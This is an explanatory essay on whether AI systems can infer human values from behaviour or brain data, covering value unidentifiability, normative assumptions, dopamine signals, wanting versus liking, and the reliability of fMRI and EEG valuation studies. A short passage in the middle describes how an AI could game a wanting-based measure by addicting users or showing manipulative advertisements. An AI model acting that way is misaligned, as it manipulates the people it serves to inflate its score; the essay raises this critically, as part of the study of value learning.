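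Any program that explains a person's behaviour has to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The silly explanations are barely longer than that. A programmer can produce the indifferent planner by storing the behaviour and adding a reward function that is always zero, or the perfect planner by instead adding a rule that gives one point for following the stored behaviour. The perverse planner needs two more minus signs. Forbidding all three doesn't help much, because hybrids, such as a man who is an indifferent planner on weekdays and a perfect one at weekends, are almost as short.

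The sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price came from the digits and how much from a love of chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, though they call this a conjecture.

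A weakness of the conjecture is that similar reasoning would seem to undermine physics. Somebody could "explain" the universe with a law that simply lists everything that happens. Physicists don't worry about this, because they expect a compact set of laws that generates the list to be shorter than the list itself. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is likewise to start from her actual goals and biases, in which case the simplest explanation would be the right one. The complexity of human goals doesn't rule this out, since the shortest program for human behaviour must be complicated too.

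The problem of minus signs is harder to solve. Engineers often write a goal as a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and the resulting machine behaves the same way. Which version is slightly shorter depends on the programming language. So even if simplicity led an AI to the quantity that drives someone's behaviour, simplicity might not show whether that quantity is good or bad for her.

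### What an AI would have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. For example, most people assume that a red face and shouting mean anger, and that a person's desires change more slowly than their beliefs.

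RLHF also relies on a normative assumption, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters usually pick what they value more and make mistakes only at random. This assumption excludes perverse and indifferent raters, and it works badly when raters make consistent mistakes, such as habitually preferring confident false answers to hesitant true ones.

Brain data might replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, though he has been betting as if he held them. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, even though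 one reward function is the exact negative of the other.

The two Alices do different calculations, however. One estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50%, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below 50%. Anyone who could read the calculation would know whether she wanted love or money.

But reading a brain requires knowing what its parts mean, and neurons don't come with labels like the "chance of winning" a programmer might give a variable. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless there was also a way to work out the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. There may also be no part of the brain that corresponds to a preference, and the word may be an observer's summary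 of what the whole brain does.

### Starting from what mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose taking some assumptions about human values from the neuroscience of emotion. They divide human values into those shared with other mammals, the contribution of human thinking, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural history.

For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief of separation. Panksepp and Biven trace these mainly to old regions deep in the brain, below the cortex. Sarma and Hay would give an AI this list as a first, uncertain guess about what people value and let it refine the guess by watching them. With a better first guess, the AI needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful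 mistakes while it learns. They imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that already expected people to form attachments might work that out before it cooked the pet.

The list would also help keep an AI from reading people's values with the sign reversed. If designers build in the assumption that separation from its mother is bad for a young animal, the AI can no longer conclude that a crying child is pursuing what it hates. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption.

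The list gives an AI little guidance, though. It includes rage, and a driver who has just been cut off may have a strong mammalian urge to ram the other car. Sarma and Hay say that mammalian values aren't the same as human values, but their list gives no rule for deciding which urges an AI should serve.

Sarma and Hay also suggest that a more capable mind might resolve many cultural conflicts by finding the wants behind people's stated preferences. Two friends who want Indian and Italian food may really want spice and noodles, and then a Thai restaurant suits both. Klingefjord and colleagues share this hope. Abortion is as hard a case here as it was for Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews, since both sides already have the system for care and disagree about whether a fetus is owed it.

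Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) later revised the division in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They kept the rewards common to all mammals, added specifically human elaborations such as gift-giving and storytelling, and made the last part what people conclude when they deliberate about their own values. This is an improvement because it distinguishes what the driver feels in traffic from what he would conclude about it later.

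### Checking the neuroscience first

Designers who base an AI on published findings risk relying on false ones. Large replication projects had found that many published psychology results didn't hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, therefore proposed that researchers identify the findings that theories of human values depend on most, and try to replicate those first. Experts would nominate studies and debate them until they agreed on priorities. By 2018 the three had set up an online project to collect nominations.

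Their own example is disputed. Panksepp held that emotions come from evolved programs in the brain. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, holds that people largely construct emotions from social experience, and she doubts many of the studies behind the older view. If she is right, Panksepp's seven systems may be categories that scientists imposed on the brain.

Replication can settle only part of this dispute. A laboratory might confirm a hundred times that stimulating a certain brain region makes a rat freeze, and researchers could still disagree about whether the rat is afraid. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that replication suits only some of the relevant work and propose workshops and expert debate for the rest. Their proposal is inexpensive and sensible, but it checks the observations without settling how to interpret them, which is where the normative assumptions come in.

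### Working out the brain's rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One chapter covers whether researchers could work out the brain's reward functions and use them to set an AI's goals.

The brain produces its own rewards rather than receiving them from outside. It has many kinds, including rewards for food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Most of them shrink as a person gets more of what she wanted, so water is very rewarding when she is thirsty and much less so after she has drunk. They also change over a lifetime. A single fixed reward function, like the one in the table above, is therefore a poor model of even one person.

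One of their suggestions is to calculate rewards from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Some dopamine neurons fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. In the standard theory, leaving aside that later rewards count for less, this signal is a prediction error:

prediction error = reward + value expected from now on − value expected before

If researchers could measure a person's prediction error and how much value they expected before and after a reward, they could calculate the reward. Suppose a person expected 5 units of value, has a prediction error of +2, and now expects another 4. Then the reward was 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. This would avoid part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because researchers would calculate the reward from a brain signal instead of guessing why the person acted. But Mineault and colleagues warn that different dopamine neurons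 carry different signals, and that these signals vary with the person's internal state and over time.

Songbirds provide the best evidence that such signals can reflect learned standards as well as hunger and thirst. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire when a note matches the remembered song better than expected. Human tastes and ideals might work in a similar way, though nobody has traced them in this detail.

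Another approach is to train artificial networks for different goals and see which one becomes most like the brain. But a match with the brain can leave the brain's goal uncertain, just as a match with behaviour does. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts, even though the listeners presumably weren't translating from German.

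Mineault and colleagues would copy only the useful human rewards and discard drives such as aggression and the pursuit of power. That seems wise, but somebody has to decide which drives deserve copying, and they can't do that from the brain data alone.

Byrnes has developed the most detailed theory along these lines. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay, describes how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing very little, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain. The steering circuits can't represent a learned idea such as "a scientist I admire", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict, from a person's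 thoughts, how the steering subsystem will react. These "thought assessors" connect the learned idea to the steering subsystem's reaction.

Some evidence supports the division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specific drives there. But Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details, and testing it would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

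Byrnes wants to use this division to understand the drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them, and build them into an AI. The division works poorly as the missing normative assumption. If the steering subsystem were the reward function and everything else were the planner, an AI could serve people best by stimulating the hypothalamus directly. The AI would also have to treat a commitment to justice as a roundabout way of getting a pleasant signal, though most people would say that the commitment is itself the value.

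### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Even with a good map of the brain's reward circuits, designers would still have to decide which of several things to call "value". Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades distinguishing two of them. He calls the pull of something on a person or animal "wanting", and the pleasure of having it "liking".

Berridge measures liking by facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, and so do human babies. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine showed the opposite pattern. They went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but gave no sign of enjoying it more. Dopamine therefore seems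 to matter much more for wanting than for liking. (Treating a lick of the lips as pleasure is itself a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.)

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The change can last for years after the person quits.

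A woman who gave up heroin two years ago might feel an overwhelming craving when she passes the street where she used to buy it, even though she knows from experience that the drug would bring her little pleasure. She would get rid of the craving forever if she could. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a person as an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move her. Endorsing a desire means wanting it to move you, and she does not endorse her craving.

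An AI that served a recovering heroin user's cravings would buy her heroin. If it served her pleasure, it might look for a more enjoyable drug, and if it served what she endorses, it would help her get home without buying any. If she gives in and buys the drug, an observer can't tell from the purchase alone which AI would have acted in her interest. Brain data might show that she craves the drug strongly but enjoys it little, which would be useful evidence that something has gone wrong, but it wouldn't show that her wish to stay clean should take priority.

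The gap between wanting and liking also lets an AI cheat. If designers measured values by wanting, an AI could score very well by making its users addicted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that they love the product. Injecting people with a drug would be an extreme version of this.

Armstrong's later research agenda moves towards giving priority to the preferences a person endorses, though they may not always deserve it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the method as collecting many small preferences, each tied to the mental model in which the person formed it, then combining them from the top down, so that preferences about preferences come first. The woman's wish to be free of the craving would shape how the AI treats the craving.

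But people can endorse the wrong things. A gay man raised to believe that homosexuality is a sin may sincerely wish to be rid of his desires, and many such men have later concluded that nothing was wrong with their desires and that the wish itself was a mistake. His case has much the same structure as the heroin user's. To tell them apart, an AI would need to know what each of them believes, where those beliefs came from, and how they would hold up if the person learned more. A single brain signal is unlikely to contain all of that information.

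### Modelling the whole person

Some proposals therefore use brain data to model the whole person and then ask what she would conclude. Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, described one in 2012 as a formal version of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. In outline, it works like this:

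1. Researchers collect a very large amount of data about one person's brain, and define a model of her as the simplest one that predicts the data.
2. They specify an imaginary setting in which the modelled person has a safe place to think, enormous computing power and as much time as she needs.
3. In this setting she eventually writes down a utility function, a complete scoring of possible futures.
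4. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever she would write.

The AI can make its best estimate of the simulation's result without running it, much as a mathematician can have good reasons to believe a theorem before anyone proves it.

The proposal avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it doesn't divide the person into a reward function and a planner. It needs only a prediction of what she would write, and data can support predictions of behaviour. The normative assumption, now explicit, is that the AI should pursue whatever she would write after that much thought. The heroin user could use her time to decide what to make of her craving, and the gay man could re-examine his religion.

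The proposal depends on her staying sane and well-meaning through centuries of thinking in a simulated room. No data about her ordinary life can show whether she would, and a small error in the model of her could grow over that time. The definition also relies on simplicity to select that model, and Christiano later argued that simplicity is an unreliable guide here too. The shortest program that reproduces her brain data might simulate an entire civilisation whose members predict the data correctly at first and then substitute their own answers. Christiano presented the proposal as a precise goal that might not be terrible, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

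June Ku's MetaEthical AI (2019) tries to infer a person's values from a model of their brain instead of asking them to write their values down. Ku assumes a computer with unlimited power and a complete description of the world's causes and effects, including every adult human brain. For each brain, a program looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's actual causal structure, summarises the person's behaviour briefly, and makes the person as rational as possible, a requirement philosophers call charity. The program then looks for the standards the person uses to decide what to value, and follows those standards to their conclusions.

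These requirements seem to help choose between the explanations in the table. An indifferent planner ignores all rewards, so it would poorly match a brain that visibly compares its options. A perverse planner makes the man as irrational as possible, so charity counts heavily against it. Ku's approach shows what an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann could look like. It also confirms their point, because charity is a normative assumption that no brain scan could supply.

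Interpreting people too charitably also causes problems. The easiest way to make an addict look rational is to assume she values the drug enough to justify the harm it does her. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a theory of rational addiction in which people plan their consumption with its later effects in mind. Ku's defence is that the program also takes into account the standards by which a person judges her own desires, and the heroin user disapproves of her craving by those standards. That works if her standards are clear and steady, but if she changes her mind about the drug from week to week, the program must determine when she is thinking clearly.

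Neither proposal is close to practical. By 2024, according to Mineault and colleagues, researchers had mapped the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain but not that of any mammal. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and the human neocortex alone has more than ten billion. Today, evidence from living human brains comes mostly from scanners, and the most widely used kind averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time.

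## What can brain imaging read about a person's values, and how reliably?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) averages activity over hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) hypothesises that brain recordings contain information about how people value things that is missing from their ratings. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company. But researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether recordings predict anything that ratings can't.

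### What the machines measure

When part of the brain works harder, fresh blood flows to it, and fMRI detects the change in blood oxygen. The change peaks about five seconds after the activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It can track activity by the millisecond, but the skull blurs the voltages together, so it is hard to tell where they came from. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and estimates blood oxygen from the light that comes back.

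| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | 2–3 millimetres, anywhere in the brain | Seconds | Lie still in a scanner |
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Several centimetres, mostly near the surface | Milliseconds | Wear a cap of electrodes |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen | 2–3 centimetres, outer surface only | Seconds | Wear a cap or headband |

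Researchers link value mainly to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the brain behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, which is much deeper and includes the nucleus accumbens. The light from fNIRS can't reach the striatum, and EEG hardly picks up its activity. A designer who wants a wearable device therefore has to give up the striatum's signal, one of the best-studied signals of value.

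### A valuation experiment, step by step

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, ran a typical experiment with an unusual second half. The first half went like this:

1. Thirty people lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at 36 appeals for money to make documentary films, all taken from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each appeal began with a picture for two seconds, followed by a description for six.
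2. The scanner recorded an image of the whole brain every two seconds.
3. After each appeal, the person had four seconds to say whether to fund it. They each had $5 to spend, and one of their choices, picked at random, counted for real. After the scan they rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel.
4. The researchers looked for a relationship between the brain activity and the choices or ratings.

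In its simplest form, the last step fits this equation:

signal = b0 + b1 × value + noise

b0 is the signal for something with a value of zero, and b1 is how much the signal rises with each extra point of value. Suppose b0 is 0.1% and b1 is 0.05%. A project that someone rates 2 should then produce a signal of 0.2%, and one they rate 6 should produce 0.4%. If noise typically moves a single reading up or down by 0.5%, the difference will still be clear over many hundreds of readings, but one reading of 0.3% could easily come from either project. We can therefore be confident that a region's signal rises with value, even though a single reading is a poor guide to how much someone values a particular project.

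Researchers can't estimate b1 from brain scans alone. They also need values to put into the equation, and those come from what people say or choose. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, a review, describes the usual procedure, in which economists and neuroscientists infer that option A has the higher value because the person chose it. If the person chose A by mistake, the model will still treat A as the option they value more. Brain data collected this way therefore don't supply the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing.

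### Snacks, money and faces on one scale

Many neuroscientists think the brain compares very different things, such as an ice cream and a magazine, by converting both into a "common currency", a single signal that rises with value whatever the object is. In a 2009 experiment by Vikram Chib and his colleagues, people made choices about money, snacks and trinkets. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a literature review, activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people were willing to pay for all three.

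Later work mostly supports this. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, describes a meta-analysis in which four regions responded to the value of rewards in general, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of each type of reward. In *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018), people chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained to read value from brain activity in the visual trials could also read it in the spoken trials, and vice versa, so the signal didn't depend on whether people saw or heard the lottery.

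Researchers still disagree about the word "currency". *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, another review, reports that a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity within the same range. It describes this as a common scale, but argues that the brain must also keep track of which reward is which, since a hungry person can't act on "something good" without knowing that it's food. This distinction matters for measuring values because a single number might show how strongly a person is drawn to an option but not what she wants from it, which Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews tried to find out.

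The signal appears even when people aren't making a choice or being asked about value. In 2009, Maël Lebreton and his colleagues showed people faces, houses and paintings. The value regions responded more to pictures that people found pleasant, even while people were estimating how old the pictures' subjects were. In 2014, Alec Smith and his colleagues had people look at pictures of snacks without choosing anything, then pick between them. Brain activity during the viewing predicted the later choices better than chance, including choices about snacks that the researchers hadn't used to build the model. Asking people is an easier way to learn which snacks they prefer, but this method could be useful where people can't make the choice in question or won't answer honestly.

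Nearly all of this evidence concerns things people buy, eat or look at. Moral judgments are closer to what most people mean by values, and they seem to involve some of the same brain regions. Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene (2010) asked people in a scanner whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a group, and varied the size of the group and its chances of dying otherwise. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum tracked the expected number of lives at stake.

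Greene had earlier found that dilemmas involving direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion than dilemmas about flipping a switch. He has used results like this to argue that people should be suspicious of the feeling that pushing is worse. The philosopher Selim Berker replied that the scans add nothing to the argument, because it depends on first deciding that the difference between pushing and switching is morally irrelevant, which no scan shows. Berker seems right. Imaging can help explain why someone makes a moral judgment, but an AI still needs another reason to trust or discount that judgment.

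### Does a scan beat asking?

Genevsky and colleagues' experiment lets us directly compare brain activity and people's ratings as predictors of their choices. Both value regions were more active when a person was about to fund a project. But a program that used activity in selected brain regions predicted individual choices with only 57.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A program that used people's ratings reached 86.4%. Using ratings and brain activity together gave 85.7%, so adding the scan did not improve the predictions.

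This comparison makes the ratings look more predictive than they are, because people gave them after choosing. Someone who has just agreed to fund a film will probably remember that and say she likes it. A fairer test would have collected the ratings first. Still, the order probably doesn't account for a gap of almost 30 points.

The second half of the experiment gave the opposite result. After the real Kickstarter campaigns ended, the researchers checked whether the scanned group's responses had forecast which ones reached their targets, as exactly half did. The group's average ratings and choices were 52.9% accurate, no better than guessing. Forecasts from activity in the selected brain regions were 59.1% accurate, and those from a program that used the whole brain were 67% accurate. The useful region was the nucleus accumbens, and activity in the prefrontal region didn't help. In a second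 experiment, with 32 other people, accuracy was 55.8% for behaviour and 61.1% for the selected regions.

Each experiment had only 36 projects, so 59% accuracy means about 21 correct forecasts, three more than coin flips would get on average. Simpler rules do as well or better. In the first experiment, 83% of appeals with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with 17% for places and 50% for text. There were 12 of each, so predicting success for faces and failure for everything else would have been right 26 times out of 36, or 72%, though that rule, unlike the brain-based forecasts, has the benefit of hindsight. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 projects failed. Predicting failure every time would have been right 61.1% of the time, the same as forecasts from the brain regions, unless the researchers first balanced successes and failures, which they describe doing only for the individual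 choices.

The better evidence comes from Genevsky and colleagues' statistical models, which account for the type of picture. Accumbens activity was still related to success in both experiments, while ratings and choices weren't. So accumbens activity probably carries some information about success, but they haven't shown that it makes very good forecasts.

Why would a brain region forecast strangers' behaviour better than the person's own decision does? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation. They split the value of an option to one person into two parts:

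value to this person = part shared with other people + part particular to her

On their account, the accumbens reflects a quick emotional reaction that most people share. The prefrontal cortex then adds memories, circumstances and second thoughts, which differ from person to person. Both affect what a person chooses, but when researchers use a small group to forecast the choices of a large one, the individual differences are mostly noise.

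To test this, they reused brain scans from two earlier experiments, one on crowdfunding and one on watching videos. They also collected choices online about the same projects from 2,956 people and about the same videos from 992. For crowdfunding, the scanned group's brain activity explained 25% of the variation in the online audience's choices, and the scanned group's own choices explained 10%. For videos, the figures were 22% and under 1%. The researchers then compared the quarter of the online audience most like the scanned group, in characteristics such as age, with the quarter least like it. In the crowdfunding study, the scanned group's choices explained 19% of the variation for the similar quarter and 8% for the dissimilar one, while its brain activity explained 21% and 23%, respectively.

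As the theory predicts, people's accumbens responses to the same project also resembled each other more than their prefrontal responses did. The video results fit the theory less well, because the scanned group's choices explained almost nothing even for the people most like them. Differences between the two groups therefore can't be the main reason the choices failed.

Scanning 25 students is not a substitute for a representative survey. The method forecasts crowds well because it discards whatever is particular to each person. If a religious minority and everyone else would disagree about an AI's answer on reflection, that disagreement is discarded too. What remains is closer to a first impression, which a person may not endorse. Designers also aren't limited to choosing between the students' brain scans and the students' behaviour. If they want to know what 2,956 people would choose, they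 can ask them, as the researchers did.

EEG studies make similar claims. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* compared viewers' brain activity with the money entrepreneurs raised after a pitch. Frontal alpha asymmetry, the difference between the left and right sides of the forehead in the alpha band of brain rhythms, had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount raised, compared with 0.46 for viewers' own predictions. But the significance levels reported for these correlations imply only about 14 pitches, far too few to show that the brain measure is better. *From metric to model*, a paper on consumer neuroscience, describes an earlier study in which only asymmetry in the gamma band was significantly related to how much people would pay. If each study finds its result in a different band, some of the results are probably due to chance.

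### What activity in a region shows

Most popular claims about brain scans rely on reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. A marketing firm might scan a woman while she watches an advertisement, see activity in her ventral striatum, and conclude that she values the product. Studies of value usually support the converse, that the striatum tends to be active when people value something.

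The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed this problem in 2006 with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a region is active in 80% of cases when the process is taking place and in 30% of cases when it isn't. Suppose also that, before looking at the scan, we'd give the process a 20% chance. Then

P(process given activity) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

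The activity doubles the probability that the process is present, but the process is still more likely to be absent. If the region were active in only 5% of the other cases, the probability would be 80%. The strength of a reverse inference therefore depends heavily on how often the region is active for other reasons, and many other things activate the value regions.

Brain patterns that seem to track value may instead track importance, meaning how strongly something grabs attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that studies which read value from brain patterns across different kinds of goods used only rewards. A bigger reward is both better and more attention-grabbing, so the patterns might reflect either. Only punishments separate the two, since a severe electric shock grabs attention but is very bad.

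Confidence can also be mistaken for value. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people money combined with painful shocks. While people considered an offer, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much it was worth to them. When they committed to a decision a little later, activity in the same region tracked how sure they were. Because someone can be completely sure about refusing an offer, an AI that read her brain activity as she decided might conclude that she wanted it.

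Curiosity is harder to classify. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* reports that people who could choose whether to see a disturbing image did so 80.6% of the time, and said that curiosity guided them more than it did for pleasant images. Their choices agreed with the activity in their reward circuitry, so neither measure can be used to correct the other. An AI that relied on either one would keep showing its users gruesome pictures that many of them would wish they hadn't been shown.

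Even the direction of the signal can change. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, scanned macaque monkeys during two tasks. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected the value of the monkeys' choices, as it does in humans, but with the opposite sign. The researchers could not have discovered this from the scans alone, because they also needed to know which options the monkeys preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity of sign in behaviour.

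Researchers can make reverse inference much safer by training a program to recognise patterns across many small points in the brain and then testing it on new cases, as Shuster and Levy did. The test gives them a measured error rate, so they don't have to guess how specific a region is to one mental process. But Shuster and Levy measured that error rate on lotteries, and it could be much higher for a question about abortion.

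### Would a second scan agree?

A rater who scores the same chatbot reply 10 and then 100 probably has no settled view of it. The same test applies to scans. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, collected 90 experiments in which about a thousand people had performed a task in a scanner more than once. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

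reliability = (variance between people) / (variance between people + variance between one person's scans)

If results have a variance of 4 between people and 6 between scans of the same person, reliability is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The average reliability across the experiments was 0.397. Scientists usually count anything under 0.4 as poor, and Elliott and colleagues cite 0.9 as the standard for drawing conclusions about an individual.

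They also checked two newer datasets, in which 45 and 20 people were scanned twice, a few months apart, on modern scanners. The 11 tasks included two in which people could win money. In the regions that the tasks were supposed to activate, reliability ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Each kind of brain-structure measurement from the same people had an average reliability above 0.8, so the scanners didn't cause the low reliability in the tasks.

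These results are compatible with decades of findings about value, because a group average can stay the same while individuals change. Suppose Ruth's striatum responds to winning money with a 0.6% signal in March and 0.4% in June, while Sam's goes from 0.4% to 0.6%. The average is 0.5% both times, so an experiment that measures the group average replicates perfectly. But anyone who concluded in March that Ruth cares more about money than Sam does would have to conclude the opposite in June. Elliott and colleagues explain that the tasks are bad at telling people apart because researchers designed them to produce the same response in everyone.

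Behavioural measures can be unreliable too. Elliott and colleagues quote a reliability of 0.45 for the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of ink while ignoring the word it spells. But *The YOUth cohort study*, which tested how well adults could hold back a response, found a reliability of 0.85 for behaviour and only 0.44 to 0.52 for brain activity during the same task.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, replied that reliability depends on what researchers measure. The preprint of their reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, attributes low reliability to small samples, the choice of tasks and the outdated practice of averaging over whole brain regions. Models that combine information from across the brain had reliabilities above 0.75 over short intervals. The preprint adds that some uses of fMRI don't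 require stable differences between people. Forecasting a crowdfunding campaign is presumably one of them, since it averages over the whole group.

Their main example is a pattern of brain activity called the Neurologic Pain Signature. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 295 people from eight studies, and a later paper by Spisak, Bingel and Wager gives its reliability as 0.84. Tor Wager, who led the development of the signature, is an author of all these papers. The signature shows that a scan can reliably measure something people care about. But pain is an unusually favourable case, because an experimenter can apply a hot plate at a known temperature and check the signature against it. Researchers have no comparable stimulus for loyalty or justice.

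A designer may want to use brain imaging to measure lasting traits, such as how much a person cares about tradition. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined links between brain measurements and people's characteristics in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In the dataset analysed most closely, the typical correlation was 0.01, and the largest that was replicated in new data was 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the differences between people. Brain-imaging studies often have about 25 participants. At that size, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation extended 0.52 in either direction, so two teams studying the same question could reach opposite conclusions by chance.

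One check by Marek and colleagues is especially relevant to comparing brain imaging with asking people. Activity in one brain network during a memory task had a correlation of 0.34 with general cognitive ability. People's accuracy on the task, which can be measured without a scanner, had a correlation of 0.54 with it. Once the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation with brain activity fell to 0.14.

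Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected to the requirement for thousands of people. Marek and colleagues had partly tested their whole-brain models on the same people they had used to build them. A flexible model can always fit patterns in its training data, and Spisak and colleagues showed that, without a test on separate data, such a model appeared to predict even randomly shuffled scores with a correlation of about 0.5. When they tested the models on separate data and used a different prediction method, samples of 75 to 500 people gave replicable results for five of the six characteristics they tried, compared with three of six using Marek and colleagues' method.

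The reply strengthens the case for smaller studies, but it doesn't show that the predictions are strong. Spisak and colleagues call their dataset relatively high in quality and warn against generalising from it. The six characteristics they studied were age and five measures of thinking and memory. Marek and colleagues studied demographics, cognition and mental health. Neither team tested moral or political values, so how strongly those correlate with brain imaging is unknown. The correlations are unlikely to be much larger than the one for intelligence, which psychologists can measure unusually well.

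Both teams agree that a study can work with few people if it repeatedly compares Ruth's response to one option with her response to another, rather than comparing Ruth with Sam. Most valuation experiments do this, so the criticism mostly doesn't apply to them. They would still benefit from a check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for ratings, which is to show Ruth the same options again months later and see whether her brain responses rank them in the same order. Sarma and colleagues wanted scientists to replicate the findings that matter most for AI before anyone builds on them, and this check could go near the top of their list.

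### Comparing signals between people

An AI that serves more than one person will sometimes have to decide whose wish is stronger, and it can't do this just by comparing the size of their brain signals. Suppose Ruth and Sam both want the last ticket to a concert, and thinking about it raises the signal in Ruth's striatum by 0.4% and in Sam's by 0.2%. Ruth may not want the ticket twice as much as Sam does, and she may not even want it more.

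The b1 in the earlier equation differs from person to person. Ruth may value the concert as much as Sam does and have a b1 twice as large, or value it half as much and have a b1 four times as large. The size of an fMRI signal depends on a person's blood vessels, age and recent coffee as well as on their neurons. Genevsky and colleagues, like most researchers, record the signal as a percentage change from the average at the same spot in the same person's brain. They can then compare one film with another for Ruth, but a percentage change in blood signal isn't a unit of value.

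To measure each person's b1, researchers could ask Ruth and Sam to rate the concert from 1 to 7, but Ruth's 6 may mean something different from Sam's. They could ask how much each would pay, but $50 matters more to whichever of them is poorer. They could give both a spoonful of sugar and treat the responses as equal, but that assumes they enjoy sugar equally. Every method has to assume that some experience is equally strong for both people, and no measurement can establish that. A better scanner would reduce the noise but would still require this assumption. Economists have argued about this problem, which they call interpersonal comparisons of utility, since the 1930s.

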